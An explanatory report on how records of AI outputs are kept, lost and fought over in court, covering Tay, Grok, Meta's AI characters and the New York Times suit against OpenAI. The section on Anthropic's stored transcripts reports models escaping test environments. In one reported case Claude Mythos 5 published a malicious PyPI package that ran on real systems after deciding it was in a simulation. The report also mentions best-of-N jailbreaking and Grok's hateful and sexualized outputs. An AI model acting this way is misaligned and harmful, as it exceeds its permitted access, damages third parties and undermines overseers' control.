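# Preserving Evidence of What Deployed AI Systems Said and Did

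## How records of AI behavior are made and lost

Records of AI behavior are stored copies of what people gave an AI system, what it produced in reply, and what it did along the way, such as searching the web or changing a file. They matter most after something goes wrong. A person who acted on a chatbot's bad medical advice needs the record to show what the chatbot wrote, and so does a company that wants to show its system was not at fault. Courts, auditors and regulators have begun to rely on such records when they judge intent and assign responsibility, according to *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system for verifiable chat records.

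The company that runs an AI system usually holds the fullest record of what the system said and did, and may be free to delete it. Users may have already deleted their own copies. To prevent such losses, outsiders can archive AI outputs, lawmakers can require companies to keep logs, and courts and regulators can order a company to preserve what it has. Cryptographic fingerprints can expose later changes to a record.

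A transcript is the full text of an exchange with an AI system, including inputs and outputs. A log is a record that the operator's systems make automatically. It may hold the full transcript or only details such as the time, the account and the model version. The developer is the company that builds the model and usually runs it. A deployer is an organization that uses someone else's model in its own product or work.

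### From prompt to stored record

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website. The pharmacy is the deployer, and it rents the underlying model from a developer through an API, an interface by which one company's software sends requests to another's. A customer who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The assistant answers that it is. (Often it isn't, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding.)

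The customer sees one question and one answer, but the model received more than the question. The pharmacy's software first gave it hidden instructions, usually called a system prompt, which might tell it to keep answers short and suggest products the chain sells. The software may also have added earlier messages and stored facts about the customer. The assistant also made a tool call, a request to an outside program, to look up the drug in a database, and the result was added to the model's input. If the database returned the page for the wrong drug, the database was at fault, but someone reading a transcript without the lookup would blame the model.

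The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible token $i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Sampling settings govern the draw. The best known is the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a low temperature the top-scoring token is nearly certain to win. A higher one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance.

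The product name on a user's screen can be the wrong name for the model that answered. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed some questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a different model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

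An investigator reconstructing the ibuprofen exchange needs the input, the output, the hidden instructions, the exact model version, the sampling settings, the tool calls with their results, and the time and account. The model may also have produced intermediate reasoning. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that the company collects the "thinking steps" its Gemini models produce on the way to an answer.

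Copies of all this are stored in different places. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, distinguishes two kinds of stored data in its developer documentation. It keeps abuse monitoring logs to catch misuse, and these may include prompts and responses. Application state is data that a feature stores in order to work, such as a conversation the customer wants to resume. The pharmacy may also save a copy, and the customer may take a screenshot.

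A customer's copy of a conversation is weak evidence. Xing and colleagues point out that anyone can forge a screenshot or quietly edit exported text, and that a share link often opens whatever the company's server holds at that moment. Users can also edit an earlier question or have the system regenerate an answer, which splits the conversation into branches and makes it unclear which branch is the record.

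### Who can make a record disappear

Users can delete their ChatGPT conversations, but this does not delete files they saved separately. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Data that ChatGPT pulled in from a connected app is deleted with the conversation, according to OpenAI's help page on archiving.

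A developer can delete records of AI behavior on a large scale. In July 2026 a security researcher reported that Grok Build, a coding assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI (which Axios calls SpaceXAI), was uploading customers' entire code repositories. In one test the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Musk announced that the company would delete all user data uploaded up to then. It remained unclear how customers could verify the deletion, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Deleting the data was a sensible way to protect customers' secrets, but it would also destroy the best evidence of what the tool had taken and from whom.

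Platforms, the sites and cloud services through which people use a model, may hold copies under their own rules. xAI's consumer FAQ (2025) directs people who use Grok on the social network X to X's help center for deletion. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, when a business uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the retained data stays in that cloud. A platform typically removes the copy it hosts, such as a public post, but the developer may still have a log.

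A deployer's control over conversation records depends on its contract and its settings. According to Google's guide for organizations, administrators of Google Workspace, its office suite, decide whether employees may delete individual Gemini conversations. Administrators can also have inactive conversations deleted after a period such as 3 months, 18 months or 3 years, or keep them indefinitely, and the employees who had those conversations may have no say.

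Most deletion happens automatically when records expire, and parts of the same exchange can expire at different times. For one of its main API services, OpenAI stores response data for at least 30 days by default but keeps the audio of a spoken reply for only an hour. Working files in a hosted container are lost when the container is deleted, so the model's answer can remain on record after the files it used are gone.

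### How long the companies keep chats

A retention period is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it. Apart from the minimum periods that some laws set for certain logs, companies mostly choose their own. Google and xAI publish theirs in the notice and FAQ already mentioned, OpenAI in its help pages, and Anthropic in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* For consumer accounts the periods are these:

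| Company | Saved chats | Temporary or private chats | What can outlast the user's deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | De-identified copies; material the company must keep for legal or security reasons |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 30 days by default | Chats that safety systems flag, up to 2 years; data sent with feedback, 5 years |
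| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | About two months, up from 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have seen, up to 3 years |
| xAI (Grok) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | De-identified copies; material kept for safety, security or legal reasons |

The xAI FAQ dates from May 2025, but the company's privacy policy of May 2026 gives the same 30-day period, in a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days*. Google's figure for temporary chats is only weeks old, and its notice of October 26, 2026 still gave 72 hours. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* that the company announced the longer period in mid-November, to take effect worldwide over the following weeks. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Google зберігатиме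 чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*, linked to an archived copy of Google's help page for the old figure.

The exceptions in the last column are less useful to an injured user than the long retention periods suggest. De-identification removes names and other direct identifiers, and OpenAI's exception covers chats that it has also disconnected from the account, so a person may have no way to find their own conversation among them. The same problem applies to the de-identified copies that Anthropic may keep for up to five years if a user allows training on their chats. When Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. After the text is deleted, a log may still show that the chat was flagged, but there will be no transcript to explain why.

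A court can override any of these retention periods with a preservation order, which requires a company to keep material it would otherwise delete. OpenAI was under such an order for part of 2025. Its duty to keep new chats indefinitely ended on September 26 of that year, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

Businesses that reach a model through an API have different terms, though the usual default retention period is again about 30 days at OpenAI, at Anthropic (Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*) and at xAI (SpaceXSI's *Security*). But some customers have zero data retention, which means that, with small exceptions, the developer stores neither the prompts nor the answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI, for example, still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, according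 to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). xAI advises most customers against zero data retention, partly because it could never recover the content or produce it for anyone. Its audit log still records administrative events, such as the creation of an access key, but not prompts or answers. If the pharmacy had zero data retention and saved nothing itself, the ibuprofen answer would survive only if the customer had kept a copy.

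On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, even for customers who had agreements to the contrary. It argued on safety grounds that some attacks are visible only across many requests, so a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss them. Many firms in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise announced in September, under which automated monitoring continues but the stored data can sit in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The 30-day minimum remains the default, and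 eligible firms can have zero retention temporarily during the changeover, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. OpenAI previewed a similar design in August.

If a deployer uses this kind of storage, the transcript may well survive, but the deployer holds it. Someone harmed by the pharmacy's assistant would have to get the record from the pharmacy, which may be the party they want to sue.

### Why asking the model again is no substitute

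If the record is gone, putting the same question to the same system may not reproduce the original answer, because the system draws each token at random. If the model had given each token of a 200-token answer a 90% chance, the probability of getting the same 200 tokens again would be $0.9^{200}$, less than one in a billion. Many of the alternatives would differ only in wording, but some could differ in substance. Attackers exploit this variation in what Anthropic describes as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which they send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A proper warning about ibuprofen on the second try is therefore weak evidence that the customer got one on the first. Asking a thousand times would show how often the system gives the dangerous answer, but not whether this customer received it.

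The system may also have changed in the meantime. The pharmacy can rewrite its hidden instructions in an afternoon, and the customer's screen will look the same. Grok Build's uploads appeared to stop soon after the researcher published his findings, even though users had installed no update, which suggested to Axios that the company had changed something on its own side. Anyone who tested the same installed program a week later might have found nothing wrong.

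Sometimes the system that produced an output is no longer available for testing. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, less than a week after their release. Both have since returned, but Anthropic added successors to its list of covered models on August 31 and November 9, so a customer who sends "Claude Fable" the same question in December may be using a different model. OpenAI shut down its Videos API, a video-generation service, on September 24, so an investigator with a suspicious clip from that service can no longer send it a prompt.

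### Five tests of a record

Since the original record is so hard to replace, its quality matters. Five properties decide how much it can prove.

- *Existence*: at least one copy survives.
- *Completeness*: no record is missing from the set. For a single conversation, that means every turn and every tool call, along with the instructions the user never saw.
- *Integrity*: the record has not changed since the system made it.
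- *Attribution*: an investigator can tie the record to the model and settings that produced it. A version number in the log is the simple way, and researchers are testing methods that work from the output itself.
- *Access*: the person who needs the record can get it, in time and in readable form. Export tools help; SpaceXSI counted 229,589 downloads of account data in 2025.

A hash can check a record's integrity, meaning whether the record has been altered. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a piece of data, and changing even a comma changes the fingerprint. The check works only if someone other than the record's keeper holds the original fingerprint, because a person who alters a file can also compute a new hash for it.

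Suppose the pharmacy saves the text of each chat and emails the customer a hash of the file the same day. Eight weeks later the customer, who has been in hospital with internal bleeding, asks for the record. The developer's log expired after 30 days, but the pharmacy still has its file and gives it to her, so the record passes on existence and access. It also passes on integrity, because the file's hash matches the one in the email. It fails on completeness because the file contains only the question and the answer, without the hidden instructions or the database lookup, and on attribution because the file names the assistant but not the model version. The customer can show what the assistant told her, but not whether the fault lay with the pharmacy's instructions, the database or the model.

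## Case reports of public AI outputs that were deleted

Unlike the pharmacy assistant's private answer to one customer, an AI system's post on a social network may reach thousands of people, and some will copy it before anyone takes it down. When companies have deleted such posts, outsiders have mostly kept the shocking sentences and lost the inputs that produced them, even though public outputs should be the easiest kind to preserve.

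### Tay, 2016

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. In less than 24 hours it was posting racist messages, Holocaust denial and praise of Hitler, as Motherboard reported that week. Microsoft took the bot offline and apologized. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), some users had coordinated an attack that exploited a vulnerability. The company did not describe the vulnerability, and it did not mention deleting tweets in its apology. On March 30 Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and the bot posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

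Many of Tay's worst tweets have disappeared from Twitter, but screenshots remain, and old news pages still contain some of the text. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* still includes Tay's March 24 reply to a user, "i love feminism now". The user's message is missing, so readers can't tell whether the user had dictated those words.

The hateful tweets raise the same problem. The fault lay in letting strangers choose Tay's words if users dictated the tweets, or in how Tay learned if it composed them after a day of abusive messages. In March 2016, Microsoft's engineers presumably had the data to tell which had happened, but nobody outside the company knows whether that data still exists.

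### Grok's posts of July 8, 2025

By mid-2025 xAI also owned X, where users tag its chatbot Grok in a conversation and the bot replies in public. On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Over that weekend xAI added an instruction to the system prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

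The worst posts came on Tuesday, July 8. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children killed in Texas floods "future fascists". Grok identified a woman in a screenshot as Steinberg and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with "this problem", Grok named Adolf Hitler, in a post whose text CBS News published. Asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself MechaHitler, a character from the video game Wolfenstein, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It wrote a poem in Turkish threatening President Erdoğan, one of the deleted posts described in Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025).

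By about 6 p.m. Eastern time, Grok was disowning its earlier posts. At about 7 p.m., a notice on its account announced work "to remove the inappropriate posts". xAI removed the new instruction from the system prompt the same day. Grok stopped giving public text answers, then stopped producing images. The removals followed complaints from users and from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that fights antisemitism, according to Reuters' *X removes posts by Musk chatbot Grok after antisemitism complaints* (2025).

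Journalists disagreed about who removed the posts. Reuters named X in its headline, while The Guardian's *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete posts praising Hitler from Grok chatbot* (2025) named xAI. The distinction matters because a developer that deletes posts from its own bot's account is editing the record of its own product rather than moderating a site. One company owned both the platform and the bot, so outsiders had little chance of telling which had happened. These reports also didn't give a number: CBS News wrote of "several" deleted posts, The Guardian of "some" and NPR of "many".

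The surviving copies come from outsiders. Czopek worked from screenshots of deleted posts, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, holds the full text of the Reuters and Guardian articles. Grok's praise of Hitler is not in serious doubt, since several newsrooms published the same sentences and xAI later apologized.

The copies are less reliable on detail. Semafor reported that Grok had insulted the Polish president, but the Guardian identified the target as the prime minister, Donald Tusk. CBS News and the Guardian also quote one post about Hitler differently, with "would've" in the CBS version and "would have" in the Guardian's. The difference doesn't affect the meaning, but it would change a hash, and nobody can now open the post on X to check which version is correct.

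Attribution is even less certain, because both the model's replies and the company's announcements appeared on the Grok account. Czopek attributed the 7 p.m. notice to Grok, while CBS News attributed it to xAI. The wording suggests the company wrote it, but a screenshot of the account can't prove that.

The woman in the screenshot may have been the person most directly harmed. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods, and the account that Grok tagged appeared to be unrelated to her. That account is no longer on X, and The Guardian could not confirm that a real person had run it. To show how far the false accusation had spread, she would need the original post, its view count and the replies under it, which screenshots of the text would not give her.

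### Can anyone check xAI's explanation?

The public got several explanations for the posts. One, from Grok itself, was "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". This looks false, because the retraction identified the bot as Grok 3, the same model that Czopek held responsible for the posts, and Musk did not replace Grok 3 until the next day. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

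xAI gave a fuller account late on Friday, July 11, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed an update to a "code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that handles material before it reaches the bot. xAI wrote that the update had been active for 16 hours and that outdated code in it had made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, extremist ones included. The underlying language model was not at fault, in this account. A news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre adds that xAI blamed an "unintended action" for giving Grok instructions such as not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".

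NPR instead reported that the behavior appeared to stem from the instruction xAI had deliberately added over the weekend. That instruction was in place from Sunday to Tuesday, much longer than the faulty update's 16 hours. Hateful replies should have begun soon after Sunday's change if the instruction was the main cause, but should fall almost entirely within the 16 hours if the faulty update was. Both could have contributed, and a complete, timestamped set of Grok's posts from that week would greatly help to distinguish their effects.

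The surviving screenshots are an incomplete record of what Grok posted. People saved the most outrageous replies, mostly on the day when public attention was highest, so a shortage of screenshots from Sunday is weak evidence that Grok's replies were acceptable that day. Even a complete set of Grok's posts would leave out the inputs. xAI's explanation depends on which user posts the faulty code fed to the model, and only the company could have recorded that.

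The system prompt, one part of the input, did survive. In May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub. Reporters learned of the weekend instruction from the published prompts. But if xAI is right about the cause, Grok also received instructions that the company never meant to send, and the published prompt may not have included them.

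### Taking down and destroying

Deleting a Grok reply from X ends public access to it but may leave xAI's own log of it intact. xAI wrote that it had found the cause "after careful investigation", so its engineers presumably still had some records three days after the removals began. Nobody outside the company knows whether those records included the deleted posts with their full inputs, or whether xAI has kept them since.

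Meta's removal of its AI characters left the same uncertainty. Meta launched a set of AI-run profiles on Facebook and Instagram in September 2023 and removed most of them by the summer of 2024, according to *Meta AI profiles deleted after shocking user interactions go viral* (Gülen, 2025). At the start of January 2025, after a *Financial Times* article about Meta's plans for such characters, users found the remaining profiles and began questioning them.

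A character named Liv, presented as a "proud Black queer momma of 2", told a *Washington Post* columnist that none of its creators were Black. Another character, "Grandpa Brian", told a CNN reporter that Meta had based it on interviews with retirees at a New York nonprofit called Seniors Share Wisdom. GZERO Media, which recounted both chats, noted that no such organization exists.

Meta's AI profiles began to disappear within hours of going viral, according to Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook profiles*. RNZ (2025) reported that Meta also took down the characters' posts, many of them at least a year old. Meta said it was removing the accounts to fix a bug that prevented people from blocking them.

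Part of the Liv conversation survives in screenshots that the columnist, Karen Attiah, shared and BOOM quoted. PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* (2025) includes a picture of Brian's profile. The pictures are evidence of what the characters told people, but Brian made up a nonprofit, which is a good reason not to believe what Liv said about its own creators.

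Meta's spokesperson also said that humans had managed the accounts. This makes the old posts hard to attribute, since a screenshot doesn't show whether the model or an employee wrote the caption. It was also unclear how many characters had existed. Meta said it was removing the accounts, which leaves open what happened to the data behind them, including private chats with users who were not journalists.

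### Grok's image edits and the case for deletion

In December 2025 xAI gave Grok the ability to edit images on X. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask the bot to undress her, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimates that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over the following weeks. Some of Grok's images showed children.

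X and xAI responded in stages that affected the record differently. The "Media" tab on Grok's profile was no longer available on January 1, according to the gaming site esports.gg's *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all*. Disabling a tab hides a gallery but does not by itself delete anything in it. By January 3, Grok's account had blamed "lapses in safeguards", according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). That day, X's safety account announced that the platform removes illegal content and permanently suspends offenders, and blamed users for their prompts, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

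Other measures restricted new images but did not remove old ones. xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers by January 9, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Five days later it announced that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg reported in *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, found that Grok still complied with such requests in February and March. For images already online, X promised to remove every post showing child sexual abuse or nudity without the subject's consent, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

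After India's government demanded action on January 2, X blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and permanently deleted more than 600 accounts, according to government sources cited in The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (2026). But the headline of ThePrint's *‘3,500 obscene posts & 600 accounts blocked’* (2026) describes the accounts as blocked, not deleted. The difference matters because a platform can block a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere, with the original intact on its servers. Deleting a user's account can remove the public request while Grok's image stays up, without the evidence of who asked for it. The European Commission ordered X in January to keep its internal documents and data about Grok, but outsiders can't see what X has kept.

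The women in these pictures had good reason to want them deleted. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which found isolation, ruptured social lives and a sense of existential threat. They also cite a test of X's reporting system in which complaints about nonconsensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such content got it removed quickly. The usual problem for people in this position is that the platform deletes too little and too late. Hateful text also does harm. The ADL warned that Grok's July 2025 posts would encourage antisemitism that was already surging on X.

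The company can quickly remove an image from public view to stop its spread without destroying its only record. A restricted copy can still show who requested the image, what Grok was given and whether its safeguards failed. But someone could leak or misuse that copy, and a victim may reasonably not trust the company that made the image to guard it. In most countries, a journalist or researcher can't lawfully keep child sexual abuse images, so any lasting record of those has to be held by the authorities or by a company acting under a legal duty.

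### Stored transcripts at Anthropic

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic had stored transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, and two days later it began searching them for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

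These runs were tests, not public use. In each run, a model worked on a set task while its actions were logged for review (Fortune, 2026). Record-keeping for public chatbots may be much worse, because developers have good reason to log tests in full and no customer privacy to protect when they do.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic had deleted test transcripts after 30 days, as developers often do with API data, the April record would have been gone before anyone looked for it.

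The transcripts also let investigators follow the model's actions step by step. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, and it tried and failed to get money for the phone number. It then found a free email provider and published the package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in its recorded reasoning, the model wrote that publishing would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and then it concluded that it was in a simulation.

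In August, Anthropic staff gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organization, found transcripts that the company's first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no further case of similar severity.

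Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behavior, largely because Claude kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points within the stored transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

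Outsiders can't reexamine xAI's explanation of what happened in July 2025 in this way, because they have neither the inputs nor a full set of outputs. They also depend on Anthropic for evidence, though less completely. Anthropic chose what to search, but it has published the PyPI transcript and agreed to give METR wide access to the rest.

### Deletions nobody reported

Reporters wrote about Tay, Liv and Grok because people noticed the outputs while they were still online. If a chatbot gave one user bad medical advice, the reply could disappear the same afternoon, before anyone else read it. Most of Meta's characters were gone by the summer of 2024, so the screenshots taken in January 2025 did not capture them. Case reports can't provide a deletion rate because they include only the deletions that someone caught.

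Researchers who collect Grok's posts in bulk find gaps that they can't always explain. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the media for 1,436 of 51,477 conversations (2.8%) in which Grok had made an image. Users may have deleted the files, or X may have. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that Twitter's interface for researchers also did not distinguish deletions by users from removals by the platform. *Asking Grok* (2026) describes a collection that began with 452,045 posts and ended with 169,137 complete pairs of prompt and reply. The researchers dropped pairs in which the prompt or reply had been deleted, but they also dropped replies by other bots and threads that Grok had started, so the difference does not show how many posts were deleted.

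For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025, a period that includes July 8. Their automated screening of Grok's replies flagged no identity attacks. They warn that moderators may have removed the worst outputs before the data was collected.

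## The court fight over ChatGPT's deleted conversations

A company sued in a US court must keep evidence relevant to the case, which limits what it can delete. The largest test of that duty for AI outputs so far is the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. By the publishers' count, the case involves tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations, nearly all with people outside the dispute.

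The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, and a dozen similar cases later came together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The main question is whether training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, a legal exception that permits some copying. The logs bear on a narrower question about what ChatGPT gave its users. The publishers say it sometimes repeats their articles word for word, which both sides call regurgitation. They also say it fetches their pages from the web to answer questions, which they call grounding. Both happen in private chats, so outsiders could not save copies the way they saved Grok's posts on X.

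### The order to stop deleting

The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), say they first asked the court to make OpenAI search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing the logs. OpenAI answered in January 2025 that it had no technology for identifying and keeping only the conversations containing those articles. If that was true, the court could only make OpenAI keep everything or let the evidence disappear.

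On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who oversees the exchange of evidence before trial, ordered OpenAI to save, from then on, any output logs it would normally erase and to store them separately. The publishers had alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of its consumer logs since the day the Times sued, according to a May 16 order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025). OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused within days, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

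The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers with zero data retention.

OpenAI objected on grounds of privacy and burden. It had promised users that deleted chats would be gone within 30 days. It called the demand to keep them "sweeping and unnecessary" and said it was based on speculation that the publishers might find something useful. OpenAI employee Vincent Monaco declared under oath that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content and would have to design a custom system. His cost estimates are redacted in the public copy.

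The privacy objection is strong. A person who tells a chatbot about an illness and then deletes the chat has used the main control the company offers, and the court overrode that deletion without asking them. But keeping a chat is different from disclosing it. OpenAI stored the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and neither the Times nor the court could read it. The remaining risks to users were a breach or a later demand for the same data.

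The two sides agreed to end the duty to keep new chats, with some exceptions, as of September 26, 2025. Wang approved their agreement on October 9 in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI continued to hold a limited set of chats from April to September 2025. The set presumably starts in April because chats that users deleted that month were still in the 30-day queue when the order came. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, where privacy law gives people stronger rights to have their data erased. Whether a deleted chat from that summer survives may therefore depend on where the user was.

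### Twenty million chats, 19 billion redactions

The preservation order did not give the publishers access to the logs. They needed a second order requiring OpenAI to produce them, and the parties disagreed widely on how many. In May 2025 the Times demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. By July the publishers were asking for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, as reported in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

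The publishers accepted the 20 million chats as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and argued for producing a selection of relevant chats instead. On November 7 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. In a letter a week later, OpenAI (2025) argued that her earlier rulings had dealt with preserving chats, not handing them over. It also rejected a comparison with another copyright case, in which Anthropic had offered five million prompts and answers without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI wrote that the judge in that case never had to decide the question because Anthropic had volunteered. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext".

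On December 2, Wang denied OpenAI's request to reconsider. She held that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of personal details and a protective order limiting the use of the material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Whether such chats can still be traced to people is a separate dispute. She also asked why OpenAI had paid to de-identify all 20 million logs if it never meant to produce them.

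Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but he found the privacy interest weaker here because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI and the company kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning applies to almost any chatbot. It also gives developers a reason to store less, since a court can't order a company to produce chats that no longer exist.

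OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable" at a hearing in January. OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say that even this version blacked out some of their own names and web domains, which hampered their searches. For example, a chat that quotes a Times article is hard to find if the tool has removed "New York Times" from it.

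In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, all from before the company installed a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say these are two sets, of 78 million and 10 million chats, that OpenAI compiled for an internal project called Giraffe. OpenAI had the larger set by June 2023, six months before the Times sued.

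OpenAI said in May 2026 that the 78 million chats had been available to the publishers for over a year, on a machine set up for inspecting training data. The publishers had spent months asking for those chats without knowing they were there. If both accounts are accurate, the publishers had only formal access to the records, because nobody had told them which files to open.

### Compression, deletion and substitution

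On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for conduct including spoliation, which is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. The numbers that follow come from their motion, and the extent of OpenAI's blame is in dispute.

The publishers allege that on at least 24 occasions since the Times sued, OpenAI compressed consumer logs, tens of billions in all, making them unsearchable. As they describe the system, OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable tables for about 30 days, then either deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. Ordinary text compression loses no words, but an investigator must retrieve and unpack the files before searching them, which could be very expensive for billions of files.

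Compression therefore preserves the record but makes it much harder to access. The logs are not literally "unsearchable", since OpenAI produced the 20 million sample from them. Still, Monaco declared in August 2025 that he knew of no earlier effort to pull individual records out of the main offline store. A company could do much the same thing to make evidence hard to reach without destroying it, or only to save money on storage.

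The publishers say OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs, along with billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had held with saving turned off. They also say it kept deleting after the order of May 13, 2025. When OpenAI prepared the sample of 20 million chats, more than a million of those selected were gone, and it replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.

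The publishers describe the million as 5% of the sample and put the total replaced at 10%, or over two million. Their specific figures come closer to 1.7 million, or 8.7%. The gap is small, but it is a reason to read the motion as an argument written to persuade a judge.

The charge that OpenAI defied the order is harder to assess. OpenAI said publicly in June 2025 that it was complying and had set the data aside. The publishers say the sampled chats disappeared after the parties agreed on a sample and before OpenAI delivered it, while the order was in force. But OpenAI delivered the sample in mid-December, and its duty to keep newly deleted chats had ended on September 26. Losing chats after that date may not have breached the order, although OpenAI could still have had a general duty to keep chats it knew the publishers had selected.

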